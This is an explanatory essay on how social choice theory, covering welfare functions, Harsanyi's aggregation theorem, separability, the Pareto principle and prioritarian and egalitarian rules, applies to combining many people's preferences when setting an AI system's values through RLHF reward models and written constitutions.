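# Combining many people's preferences to set an AI system's values: welfare functions, separability and the Pareto principle

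## What is being combined, and the properties a rule can have

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning the conflicting preferences of many people into one ranking, or one decision, for the group. Social choice theory, the modern study of this problem, began in the 1950s, and its usual cases are elections and public policy. AI developers now face the same problem. A company that trains a language model gives much the same model to all its users, who disagree about which requests it should refuse and how it should talk about religion. Some rule settles those disagreements, whether or not anyone at the company chose it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that aligning any algorithm whose decisions affect more than one person means reconciling those people's preferences, and that the standard training method largely avoids the question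 of how to do this.

### Where many preferences become one standard

That standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that has already learned to produce text. The developer collects prompts, samples two or more responses to each, and has human annotators pick the better one. The developer then uses these choices to fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, the developer trains the language model further to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

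The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance of a pick to the difference between two scores:

P(annotator picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The developer looks for the scores r that make the recorded picks as likely as possible. Suppose 60 percent of the picks favour A over B, and no other comparisons bear on the two. The fit then puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. That gap comes out the same whether every annotator wavers and picks A six times in ten, or six annotators in ten would always pick A and the other four would always pick B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this to an assumption that annotators are interchangeable, so that conflicting picks are just noise around a judgment everyone shares. Where people really do disagree, they argue, fitting a reward model goes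 beyond estimation and becomes aggregation: it fixes trade-offs between people's values and obscures how it fixed them. (Under ideal conditions the fitted scores order responses exactly as the Borda count, an old voting rule, would.)

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that somebody has to choose who judges the outputs, what the judges are asked, and how their answers are combined. Earlier projects hired judges through platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork rather than asking the population that the model will affect. Developers usually ask judges to select the output that best meets some criterion, such as being helpful, and in the simplest version the judges choose between two. The obvious way to combine the answers is to fit one model to all of them, but Halpern and colleagues note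 that many prominent deployments first take a majority vote on each pair, which discards the difference between a 51 percent preference and a unanimous one. If the last stage of training optimises hard, a small difference in score between two responses can move a great deal of probability from one to the other.

Preferences are also combined in an AI constitution, a written statement of principles for the system's behaviour. In the original method, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, people write the principles and language models do much of the judging. A model revises its own answers to fit principles drawn from the list. Then a feedback model is given some of the principles and two candidate answers, and the probability it assigns to each answer becomes training data for a reward model. The method still uses a reward model, but people's disagreements are now about which principles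 to choose. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the same problem at a higher level, and add that someone still has to use discretion when two principles conflict.

Here too somebody decides whom to consult, whether to ask them for principles, votes or comments on a draft, and what the drafters do with the replies. The method's inventors say they picked their first principles in a "fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. Companies now use such documents in practice. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the constitution as a crucial part of training, with content that directly shapes how Claude models behave. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), more than a dozen outside reviewers commented on it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Another reviewer, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, observed that Anthropic has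 been open that this is not a constitution "flowing from the governed". OpenAI's comparable document is the Model Spec, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, calls potentially the company's most important.

### A rule from rankings, a rule from numbers

A social welfare function is a rule that uses information about a group's members to rank options for the group. The term has two senses, which differ in the information the rule uses.

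In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that use only each person's ranking of the options to produce a group ranking, which must compare every pair of options and contain no cycles. He also wanted the rule to handle any combination of individual rankings, to follow unanimous preference, and to make the group's choice between A and B depend only on how people rank A against B. Economists call that last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) gives a practical reason for it: without it, anyone who can add or remove options can reverse the order of two others even though nobody's evaluation of those two has changed. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all of his conditions, which is one reason to want more information than rankings provide.

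In 1970, Amartya Sen proposed a framework in which the input is a number for each person under each option, called a utility. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) survey the resulting theory in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*. They avoid the word "utility" where they can, because the number need not represent what a person wants. It could be an index of life expectancy or of opportunities that an observer ascribes to the person.

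A utility can measure how good an option is *for* a person or how good it is *by that person's own values*, and the difference matters a good deal for AI systems. The two measures differ when people care about what happens to others, since someone can have a strong opinion about a policy that never affects them. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, calls preferences about what happens to others "nosy", and one of its examples is not wanting other people to see bomb-building instructions. Annotators' picks probably reflect their values more than their welfare, since developers do not usually ask which response would benefit the annotator most.

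With numbers as the input, one more step makes the theory manageable. Suppose the rule ties any two options that give everyone the same numbers. Suppose also that its ranking of two options depends only on people's numbers under those two, and that it can handle every possible set of numbers. Then, as d’Aspremont and Gevers show, the whole rule boils down to a single ranking of lists of numbers. Everything else about the options drops out. This is a real commitment (a person's rights, say, must enter through the numbers or not at all), but it allows examples as bare as this one:

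| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option x | 2 | 14 | c |
| Option y | 6 | 7 | c |

The numbers here measure how good each option is for each person, regardless of what that person thinks of it. Person 1 does badly under x and better under y. Person 2 does very well under x and only half as well under y, assuming that ratios of welfare are meaningful. Person 3 does equally well under both, at some level c, which could be 1 or 20. For example, x and y could be two default behaviours of an assistant in a kind of conversation that Person 3 never has.

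### What comparing people requires

It is easy to conclude too much from that table. Which conclusions are justified depends on which comparisons between people make sense, and d'Aspremont and Gevers make this precise by asking which changes to the numbers would preserve all the real information.

At one extreme, utilities can't be compared between people. Each person's numbers show only how that person ranks the options, so they could be replaced with any others that give the same ranking, without changing anyone else's numbers. If x and y were the only options, Arrow's rule could use only the facts that Person 1 does better under y, Person 2 does better under x, and Person 3 does equally well under both.

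Comparisons of levels add facts about who is worse off, such as that Person 1 under x is worse off than Person 2 under y. Any relabelling of the numbers must now change everyone's in the same way and keep them in order. The sizes of gains still mean nothing. If the 14 is replaced with an 8 and the other numbers are left alone, all the numbers stay in the same order, whether c is 1 or 20, but Person 2's loss in moving from x to y shrinks from 7 to 1, while Person 1's gain is still 4.

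Comparing differences in utility between people requires a common unit but not a common zero. With a common unit, Person 2's loss of 7 is larger than Person 1's gain of 4. But adding 100 to both of Person 1's numbers changes nothing meaningful, so there is no fact about which of the two is worse off. A theorist can also assume that both differences and levels are comparable, which requires a common unit and a common zero. Rules that multiply utilities together need a zero point that means something, such as the worst outcome a person could face.

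A person's choices reveal how they rank their own options, but economists have no commonly accepted procedure for deriving comparisons between people from those rankings. Arrow discussed a thought experiment he called extended sympathy, in which someone judges whether it is better to be themselves in one state or another person in a different state. Thoughtful people could reach different answers.

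Having everyone report utilities on the same scale does not make them comparable between people. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) acknowledge this in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, which defines alignment for an AI policymaker as maximising a social welfare function over time and assumes that people report utilities between fixed limits. They also find that the choice of welfare function is fairly limited and depends mostly on which comparisons one allows. Another approach is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. Arrow objected that adding an option that everyone considers worst could then change the order at the top of the group ranking, because the new option can alter different people's scales by different amounts.

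### The properties

Anonymity means that people's identities don't affect the ranking. If two people swap positions, the result is equally good, so (2, 14, c) ties with (14, 2, c).

Anonymity conflicts with a refusal to compare people's utilities. Suppose a group has two people, and each person's numbers encode only an order. Anonymity ties (1, 2) with (2, 1). Relabeling the first person's 2 as a 3 preserves that person's order, so (1, 2) must also tie with (3, 1). Anonymity ties (3, 1) with (1, 3). So (1, 2) ties with (1, 3), and the second person's gain doesn't affect the ranking. d’Aspremont and Gevers prove more generally that an anonymous ranking of utility lists that makes no comparisons between people must rank every list as equal. The Borda count can treat people alike without comparing their utilities because it does not reduce to a ranking of lists.

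The weak Pareto principle ranks one option above another if it is strictly better for everyone, so (3, 3, 3) beats (2, 2, 2). The strong form requires only that somebody does better and nobody does worse, so (3, 2, 2) also beats (2, 2, 2). Where utilities stand for people's own values, the weak form means that if everyone prefers one option, the group does too. *Welfarist Control Design* treats the weak form as a minimal requirement of efficiency, but a well-meaning designer can break it without noticing. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) gives the example of a designer who picks the option with the lowest Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. This designer would choose (5, 5) over (6, 10), although (6, 10) is better for both people.

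A rule satisfies separability of individuals if its ranking of two options never depends on the welfare levels of people who fare the same under both. If (2, 14, 1) ranks above (6, 7, 1), then (2, 14, 20) must rank above (6, 7, 20). As d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, an observer then need not worry much about who exactly belongs to the group, as long as it includes everyone with a stake. For example, a developer choosing between two refusal policies would not have to find out how well off people are if neither policy affects them.

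"Separability" has another meaning in work on AI. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) ask whether one person's view of a single decision can be independent of what the system does in other decisions. Someone who wants an algorithm for trolley problems (dilemmas about which group of people a runaway trolley should spare) not to put harm disproportionately on a protected group cannot say whom it should spare in one case without knowing whom it spares in the rest. This failure of separability across cases can arise even when only one person's opinions are considered. Separability of individuals, by contrast, is a property of the rule that combines people's preferences. A rule can violate it by taking into account inequality among the people affected by a single response, while still judging each response on its own. Flanigan and Si make much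 the same observation about an inequality-aware objective from other recent work.

Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. If (6, 7, 1) is strictly better than (2, 14, 1), then it remains strictly better when the 6 is reduced by a small enough amount. This property is desirable because these numbers will never be known exactly, and a ranking that tiny measurement errors could reverse would be of little use.

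The transfer principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, adds a concern for equality. If some utility moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, with none gained or lost in total and without reversing which of them is better off, the result is at least as good as before. For example, (4, 12, c) is at least as good as (2, 14, c). Applying the principle requires comparing utility levels, to establish who is better off, and utility differences, to establish that one person gains as much as the other loses.

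### Should Person 3 matter?

These properties do not yet rank x against y. The Pareto principle does not apply, because Person 1 does better under y and Person 2 does better under x. The transfer principle does not apply either, because Person 1 gains only 4 from the move to y while Person 2 loses 7. Separability requires only that the ranking of x and y be the same at c = 1 as at c = 20.

That requirement is less obviously right than it looks. When c is 1, Person 3 is the worst off under both options, so Person 1's 2 is not the lowest number in the group. When c is 20, Person 3 is far ahead of everyone else, and Person 1 has the lowest number under x. It seems strange that a fixed fact about a bystander could settle a conflict between two other people. But someone who cares about how well the whole group is doing, including how unequal it is, will reply that c is relevant because Person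 3 is part of the group.

The main views differ on that question and on unanimity. It is natural to treat the Pareto principle as fixed if the aim is to respect what people want. d'Aspremont and Gevers are more cautious when the aim is to judge which outcome is better. In that case, an observer should check that the unanimous group includes everyone concerned and that its members reasonably understand the issues.

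If a developer asked Person 3 to choose between x and y on the basis of personal welfare, Person 3 would be indifferent whether c was 1 or 20, so the developer could not learn c from the answer. Flanigan and Si cite a result by Ge and colleagues that sparse pairwise comparisons cannot identify the information about a population that inequality-aware objectives need. Flanigan and Si also prove a related result for separability across cases, showing that some priorities about how a system should behave overall cannot be detected from answers about single decisions, even when the analyst knows to look for them. A rule that takes c into account therefore needs evidence about c beyond the choices that developers now collect for reward models.

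## The view that each person counts separately

We can apply a rule that satisfies separability of individuals without evidence about c. In the usual rules of this kind, the amount each person adds to the group's score depends only on how that person fares. Person 3 therefore adds the same amount to x as to y and doesn't affect the comparison. The best-known example is the utilitarian sum, which picks x because Persons 1 and 2 get a total of 16 in x and 13 in y. Some other separable rules pick y.

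### Leaving bystanders out

The most direct argument for separability is about people who have nothing at stake. Suppose that Person 3 died a century ago, so that neither x nor y can make that life better or worse. If the ranking of x and y could still depend on c, whoever chose between them would first have to find out how happy Person 3 had been. The discovery of an old diary could switch the choice from y to x, and Person 1 would lose 4 units of welfare as a result. Someone on another continent who will never feel the effects of the choice likewise has no stake in it. D'Aspremont and Gevers compare ignoring such people to ignoring options that are not up for decision, which Arrow's independence condition allows.

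A separable rule can still favour the badly off. It can give more weight to a gain for Person 1 because Person 1 has only 2, but not because other people have more than 2. Egalitarians object that inequality is a relation between people, so the value of a distribution can depend on how well off Person 3 is, even if nobody can change Person 3's level.

Doubts about comparing people's utilities also lead to separability. If utilities have a common unit but no common zero, adding 19 to Person 3's utility in both x and y makes no real difference. The ranking of x and y must therefore be the same when c = 1 as when c = 20.

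Together with anonymity and the strong Pareto principle, this assumption implies that options must be ranked by the plain sum of people's numbers. D'Aspremont and Gevers give a short proof that goes back to the mathematician John Milnor, and its main step can be shown on the running example. Suppose a further option z gives (9, 7, c), so that x and z have the same total. The assumption allows us to subtract 2 from Person 1's numbers and 7 from Person 2's, which turns x into (0, 7, c) and z into (7, 0, c). These lists differ only in who holds which position, so they tie by anonymity, and x must therefore tie with z. Since z is better than y for Person 1 and no worse for anyone else, z beats y by the strong Pareto principle, and so x beats y too.

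### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum from premises about risk. His theorem concerns lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A person satisfies expected-utility theory if each outcome can be assigned a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that this is true of anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions. The preferences must be continuous and must rank every pair of lotteries without cycles. They must also satisfy an independence condition, different from Arrow's, which requires that if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is.

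Harsanyi assumed that every member of the group satisfies expected-utility theory and that the group's own ranking does too. He also assumed Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. As Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states the conclusion, the group's utility must then have the form

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Here u₁ is Person 1's utility, a₁ is a fixed weight on it, and b is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

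According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, and later writers have supplied various proofs. The central idea is that if two lotteries give each member the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's utility for a lottery therefore depends only on the list of its members' expected utilities.

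Nebel (2024) emphasises in *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism* that even this step relies on the group's ranking being transitive. Without transitivity, two options A and B could give everyone the same welfare and tie, yet A could beat a third option C that only ties with B.

If the numbers in the example are utilities of this kind, a coin flip between x and y gives Person 1 an expected utility of 4, halfway between 2 and 6. It gives Person 2 an expected utility of 10.5, and Person 3 still has c. So the list for the coin flip is halfway between the lists for x and y.

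The group also satisfies expected-utility theory, so its utility for the coin flip is halfway between its utilities for x and y. More generally, its utility for any gamble is the probability-weighted average of its utilities for the outcomes. A function of lists with this property has a constant slope, so one more unit for Person 1 adds the same amount to the group's utility, however much Person 1 or anyone else already has. Such a function is a weighted sum plus a constant. Person 3 adds a₃c to the group's utility for both x and y, which doesn't affect how the group ranks them, so Harsanyi derives separability instead of assuming it.

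It helps to see a rule that fails. The Nash product multiplies people's utilities together. Leaving out the common factor c, the product is 28 for x and 42 for y, so y wins. The independence condition then requires y to beat a coin flip between x and y. But the expected utilities for the coin flip are 4 and 10.5, and their product is also 42. A group that ranked lotteries in this way would be indifferent between having y for certain and running a 50 percent risk of ending up with x, which it considers worse. (The group could average the products of the final outcomes instead, but it could then overrule a unanimous preference between gambles.)

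As d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, Pareto indifference alone allows the weights to be zero or negative, so a group that counted Person 2's gains as losses would meet Harsanyi's premises. The strong Pareto principle ensures that the weights are positive.

The premises about risk are more controversial. Mongin notes that decision theorists no longer take for granted that rationality requires the independence condition, even for individuals. The economist Peter Diamond challenged it for groups, since holding a fair lottery for a prize can seem better than simply giving the prize to one person. People may also be unable to rank some pairs of options. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) points out that one family of rules that allows for sets of utility functions lacks an important property that Harsanyi's result guarantees.

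### The weights and the scale

Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. It also leaves open the scale of each person's utility, which has much the same effect. A person's preferences over lotteries determine their utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, so halving all of Person 2's numbers leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. But the totals for Persons 1 and 2 become 9 for x and 9.5 for y, so the sum now picks y. *Welfarist Control Design* notes that comparisons between people enter Harsanyi's sum through the weights.

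Someone who wants to add up real people's preferences therefore has to choose a scale. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a typical method. It represents each stakeholder's preferences as a list of weights on features of an outcome, scales each list so that its squared weights add up to 1, and then averages the lists. The paper acknowledges that the method needs a common scale and that one could make the weights themselves add up to 1 instead.

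The choice between those two scales can change the averaged list. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about feature A and another cares equally about A and B. The averaged list makes A worth about 2.4 times as much as B under the first method and 3 times as much under the second. The first method gives more total weight to people who care about several things, and Harsanyi's theorem does not determine whether they should have it.

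Amartya Sen also objected that the weights could change whenever anybody's preferences did, because the original theorem covers only one set of preferences at a time. Utilitarians have traditionally wanted equal weights that stay the same whatever people prefer. Mongin explains why this can't be fixed by adding a requirement to the original theorem that the group treat everyone alike. Treating people alike means that the group's ranking stays the same when two people swap utilities, but the swap creates a second set of preferences, which the theorem doesn't cover.

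Mongin therefore proved a version that covers every possible set of expected-utility functions at once. With Arrow's independence condition added, a single list of weights applies in every case, and anonymity makes the weights equal. This seems a good answer to Sen's complaint, but it requires someone to set each person's utility scale beforehand, because the rule now takes utility numbers as its input and anonymity treats one person's unit as equivalent to another's.

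In the same article, Mongin shows exactly how much comparison between people the theorem involves. If only people's numbers count, requiring the group to satisfy the expected-utility independence condition is equivalent to letting it compare people's gains and losses but not their levels. Milnor's proof assumed this kind of comparison. Some critics have concluded that Harsanyi's argument is circular. The philosopher John Broome replied that the premises include only the general possibility of comparing people, which is already implicit in asking the group to rank every pair of options, and that the specifically utilitarian way of comparing them is a conclusion.

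Mongin broadly agrees, although he doubts that any single premise contains the hidden assumption. He thinks the theorem is most defensible when used negatively, to show that a person cannot consistently accept the Pareto principle, apply expected-utility theory to each individual and to the group, and give absolute priority to the worst off.

### Whether the sum measures welfare

Sen also asked for a notion of individual utility defined independently of the theorem, and the economist John Weymark developed this into a more basic objection. The utilities in Harsanyi's sum describe how people choose between gambles, but utilitarians want to add up how well off people are, or how strongly they prefer one thing to another. Harsanyi's utilities need not match either of these.

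For example, suppose that everyone's utility, in the expected-utility sense, is the square root of their welfare. Welfare of 100 then gives utility 10, and welfare of 36 gives utility 6. Each person is cautious about welfare, and would take 36 for certain over a coin flip between 100 and 0. Now consider two people with equal weights. If one has welfare 100 and the other has 0, their utilities add up to 10. If both have welfare 36, their utilities add up to 12. The equal outcome ranks higher by Harsanyi's sum, although total welfare is 72 there and 100 in the other. Adding up utilities in this example therefore gives extra weight to the welfare of the worse off.

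Expected-utility theory doesn't establish that the square roots are the correct measure of welfare. Squaring every utility in the example leaves each person's ranking of lotteries unchanged, as long as we average a lottery's utilities before squaring. The theory singles out one way of writing the numbers for convenience, because it makes averages easy to compute.

Mongin offers a partial defence. An observer who used some other way of writing the numbers would lose information about people's attitudes to risk, and Harsanyi wanted those attitudes to inform how society treats inequality. But this doesn't show that Harsanyi was right to believe that the numbers measure how strongly people prefer things. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned in 1957 that it was a fallacy to infer this from expected-utility theory. Mongin accepts that there is no logical connection, and he reads the evidence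 as mostly unfavourable to a factual one. One could still make a normative claim, such as that the risks someone would run for a thing *ought* to determine how much it counts in a group decision, but the theorem does not support it.

### From separability to a sum

Separability can produce a sum without any premises about risk. Suppose that there are at least three people and that the ranking of lists of numbers satisfies continuity, the strong Pareto principle, anonymity and separability of individuals. Then some increasing, continuous function g exists such that the group ranks options by

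g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

The economist Gérard Debreu published the mathematics behind this additive representation theorem in 1960. To see why the theorem works, we can use a small loss to one person as a unit for measuring another person's gains. We start Person 1 at some level and find the higher level that exactly makes up for Person 3 dropping from 10 to 9. From there, we find the next level that makes up for the same drop again, and so on. Continuity ensures that these levels exist, unless Person 1's gains stop being large enough to compensate. Separability ensures that they are the same however well off Person 2 is.

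Each step is now worth the same to the group, so counting the steps gives a scale for g. Anonymity makes the scale the same for everyone, and smaller measuring rods give the values between steps. The argument needs a third person because, as d'Aspremont and Gevers note, separability adds nothing to the strong Pareto principle in a group of two. If only one of the two is affected, the Pareto principle already ranks the options by that person's welfare.

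The theorem requires g to increase but doesn't otherwise restrict its shape, which is the source of the moral disagreement. If g is a straight line, the rule is the plain sum. If g gets flatter as people become better off, a unit of welfare counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. This view, called prioritarianism, satisfies the transfer principle because moving a unit from a better-off person to a worse-off one adds more to the total than it takes away. Unlike an egalitarian rule based on gaps between people, it values each gain by the recipient's own level of welfare.

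### From the plain sum to leximin

One further property narrows down g considerably. Suppose that utilities are positive and have a meaningful zero, but that the unit is arbitrary, as with metres and feet. Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same factor should then leave the ranking alone. For this to hold, g must be a power or a logarithm:

g(u) = uᵖ / p if p is not 0, and g(u) = ln u if p is 0

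This is because the old and new scores must rank all lists in the same order, so g(2u) must be a straight-line function of g(u), and likewise for every other factor. Only powers and logarithms have this property. Ranking by these sums is the same as ranking by the power mean, ((u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p), or by its limit, the geometric mean, when p is 0. The transfer principle holds whenever p is 1 or less, and the lower p is, the more the rule favours the worse off.

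The table applies some of these rules to the example. It leaves out Person 3, who adds the same amount to both options.

| Rule | p | x | y | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 16 | 13 | x |
| Sum of square roots | 1/2 | 5.16 | 5.10 | x |
| Sum of logarithms (Nash product) | 0 | 3.33 (28) | 3.74 (42) | y |
| Minus the sum of reciprocals | −1 | −0.57 | −0.31 | y |
| Leximin | limit as p falls | lowest is 2 | lowest is 6 | y |

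The choice switches from x to y when p falls below about 0.44. A person can therefore give the badly off more weight than the plain sum does and still choose x, as the square-root example shows.

Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the utilities, which is why the Nash product appears in the middle of the family. It is named after John Nash's theory of bargaining, where the utilities are gains over what each party would get without a deal. An attractive feature of the product is that multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. For example, halving Person 2's utilities turns the products 28 and 42 into 14 and 21, so y still ranks higher.

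D'Aspremont and Gevers show that if changing any one person's unit must never affect the ranking, the only continuous rules that satisfy the strong Pareto principle are the product and its weighted versions. If the ranking must instead stay the same whenever any one person's zero changes, the only such rules are weighted sums. So the product avoids the scale problem of Harsanyi's sum, but using it requires knowing where each person's zero lies. For example, adding 10 to both of Person 1's numbers changes the products to 168 for x and 112 for y, which reverses the result.

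As p falls, the worst off get more weight, and for any two given lists the ranking matches leximin's once p is low enough. Leximin compares the worst-off person under each option, whoever that is. If they are equally badly off, it compares the second worst off, and so on. In the example it picks y for any c. When c is 1, the lowest number is 1 under both options, so leximin goes on to compare 2 with 6. The maximin rule compares only the lowest numbers, so it picks y when c is 20 but gives a tie when c is 1. Because its result changes with c, maximin is not separable, whereas leximin is.

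Leximin isn't continuous, however. It ranks (2, 14, 20) above (2, 7, 20), because the lowest numbers are equal and 14 is more than 7. If Person 1's number in the first list falls from 2 to 1.999, leximin ranks the second list higher, even though that list has only 0.001 units more for Person 1 and 7 units less for Person 2. This is why leximin doesn't have the form g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), and why the additive theorem has to assume continuity.

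Both the logarithm and the other powers depend on a meaningful zero. Suppose instead that utilities are like temperatures in Celsius, where the zero and the unit are arbitrary but the same for everyone. D'Aspremont and Gevers report a 1977 result for this case. With more than two people, a separable rule that satisfies the strong Pareto principle and a mild condition that prevents anyone from dominating must be a weighted sum (possibly with some extra way of breaking ties), leximin, or leximin's mirror image, which puts the best off first. Anyone who wants a separable rule between the sum and leximin therefore has to define zero welfare.

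### How writers on AI use these results

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster. The post argues that such an AI should put people's utilities on a common scale and add them up. It assumes that each person and the AI satisfy expected-utility theory, that the AI prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and that for at least one pair of options everyone strictly prefers the same one. Under these assumptions, the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. The post also warns that adding a separate term for equality could lead the AI to make a choice everyone opposes.

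These premises are about strict preference, while Harsanyi's is about indifference, so the post needs a step to connect them. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and everyone prefers C to D. Then everyone prefers A mixed with a small chance of C to B mixed with the same chance of D, so the AI must too. This remains true however small the chance is, so by continuity the AI can't strictly prefer B to A. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that it can't strictly prefer A to B.

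A commenter on the LessWrong post gives an example of how varying the weights can go wrong. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15. Bob values them at 100 and 150. Both would rather have the breast cancer cure. Suppose the AI doubles Alice's weight on breast cancer, which mostly affects women, and Bob's weight on prostate cancer. The prostate cancer cure then scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cancer cure scores 30 + 150 = 180, so the AI chooses the cure that neither prefers. A developer could make the same mistake by giving different groups extra weight on the topics that concern them most.

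The theorem supports the post's advice less strongly than its author suggests. It shows that an AI that satisfies expected-utility theory but doesn't maximise a weighted sum will disagree with everyone about at least one pair of lotteries. A commenter asked how likely the AI is to face such a pair and how much harm would follow, which the theorem doesn't establish. Another commenter pointed out that a requirement to leave nobody worse off than they would be without the AI may conflict with expected-utility theory.

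The discussion also covered "utility monsters", people who get far more utility from resources than others do. The author replied that one could multiply such a person's utility by a small number. This is sensible, but avoiding the bad result then depends on someone's judgment about weights, on which Harsanyi's theorem gives no guidance. The post also claims that equality is valuable only because people are risk averse, and that their utilities already reflect this. The Sen–Weymark objection applies directly to that claim.

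Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use welfare functions more cautiously. They distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. Their ideal benchmark for social alignment is a society that can score every option with a social welfare function, such as the sum of everyone's utility or the Rawlsian rule, under which only the worst-off person's welfare counts. They add that if utility is proportional to consumption, maximising the sum means maximising total consumption, regardless of who gets it.

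Korinek and Balwit think that, in practice, society's preferences are too incomplete for such a score, and that an AI system should follow only the rankings on which people broadly agree. One of their reasons, given in a note, is that a sum of everyone's utilities may lead to Pareto-dominated outcomes, which are worse for some people and better for none than an available alternative. This can't happen for a fixed group of people, because the alternative always has a larger sum. It could happen if the options differ in who exists, or if the numbers in the sum misrepresent what people want.

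More recent papers on training cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up users' utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) presents it as a motive for learning a reward function that sums them, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* cites it as a justification for considering only weighted sums. Sums are also convenient for training because, if each person's utility is a weighted combination of the same features of a response, the sum of everyone's utilities is too, so a single reward model of the same kind can represent it. This is generally not true of the product of their utilities.

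But these papers measure utility differently from Harsanyi. *The Sign Estimator* acknowledges in a footnote that its utilities are for outcomes that are certain, not for lotteries. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, each person's utilities come from a Bradley–Terry model of that person's choices, so their scale reflects how consistently the person chooses. Someone who picks A over B 88 percent of the time has a utility gap of about 2, and someone who picks B over A 60 percent of the time has a gap of about 0.4. With equal weights, the first person outweighs four of the second, even though the difference might only reflect how carefully each person reads. The paper allows unequal weights, which could correct for this if someone knew the right weights. But if Bradley–Terry utilities are a curved function of the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem, no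 choice of weights would be enough in general.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, rely on separability itself. Their AI tries to preserve people's power rather than learn what they want. A person's power depends on how many possible goals they could attain and how reliably. To combine a person's goals into one measure, Heitzig and Potham assume continuity, equal treatment of goals, a form of separability, and that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. These assumptions make the measure a sum with one term per goal, as in the additive theorem. Heitzig and Potham also require that discounting every goal by the same factor not change the ranking, which makes each term a power function. The exponent is greater than 1 because they want two certain options to count for more than two coin tosses.

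Across people, Heitzig and Potham again assume anonymity, continuity and separability, but here they want strong aversion to inequality. If each person can attain some number of goals for certain, their formula raises each person's number to a negative power, adds the results and takes the negative of the sum, which makes it a member of the family in the table. With an exponent of −1, two people who can each attain 8 goals score −(1/8 + 1/8) = −1/4. If one of them drops to 4 goals, that person alone contributes −1/4, so the total is worse than before however many goals the other one gains. Heitzig and Potham want some losses to be too large for anyone else's gain to offset, because their main worry is that AI will leave people without power.

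## The view that the whole distribution matters

Egalitarians reject separability because they think a gap in welfare between people can be bad in itself. A rule that reflects this view has to be based on everyone's welfare levels taken together.

### Inequality as a relation between people

The philosopher Larry Temkin treats equality as part of fairness. In *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003), he argues that it is bad, because unfair, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. He sees nothing unfair in a prisoner being worse off than other citizens if the prisoner could have done as well as anyone else but freely chose a life of crime. He also considers equality one ideal among several, and perhaps not the most important, so equality doesn't always determine what we should do.

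A person's welfare level alone can't show whether they are worse off than others, since a level of 2 could be the lowest in a group or the highest. A rule that scores each person's level separately and adds up the scores therefore can't account for the unfairness of some people being worse off than others, however strongly it favours people who have little. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, uses this difference to distinguish prioritarianism, which has an additively separable value function, from egalitarianism, which does not.

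Broome also describes two alternatives that prioritarians must consider equally good, although egalitarians must prefer one of them. Two gambles can produce this pattern. In the first, a coin toss decides whether two people both get a welfare of 2 or both get 1. In the second, it decides which of them gets 2 and which gets 1. The expected value of g(u₁) + g(u₂) is g(1) + g(2) in both gambles, so a prioritarian sum ranks them equally. An egalitarian can prefer the first, because the second is certain to leave one person worse off than the other through bad luck. But each person has the same chances in both gambles and is therefore indifferent between them, so the egalitarian preference violates Pareto indifference, one of Harsanyi's premises about lotteries.

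Temkin's main example involves no gambles. He imagines two daughters, Andrea and Becky, who both have excellent lives. Andrea's is slightly better in every way, purely by luck, and she keeps finding $20 bills on her walks while Becky never does. If Temkin were out with them and saw a bill first, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it. Temkin uses the example to reply to Roger Crisp, who thinks nobody should get priority once their life is good enough. However, prioritarians would also favour Becky.

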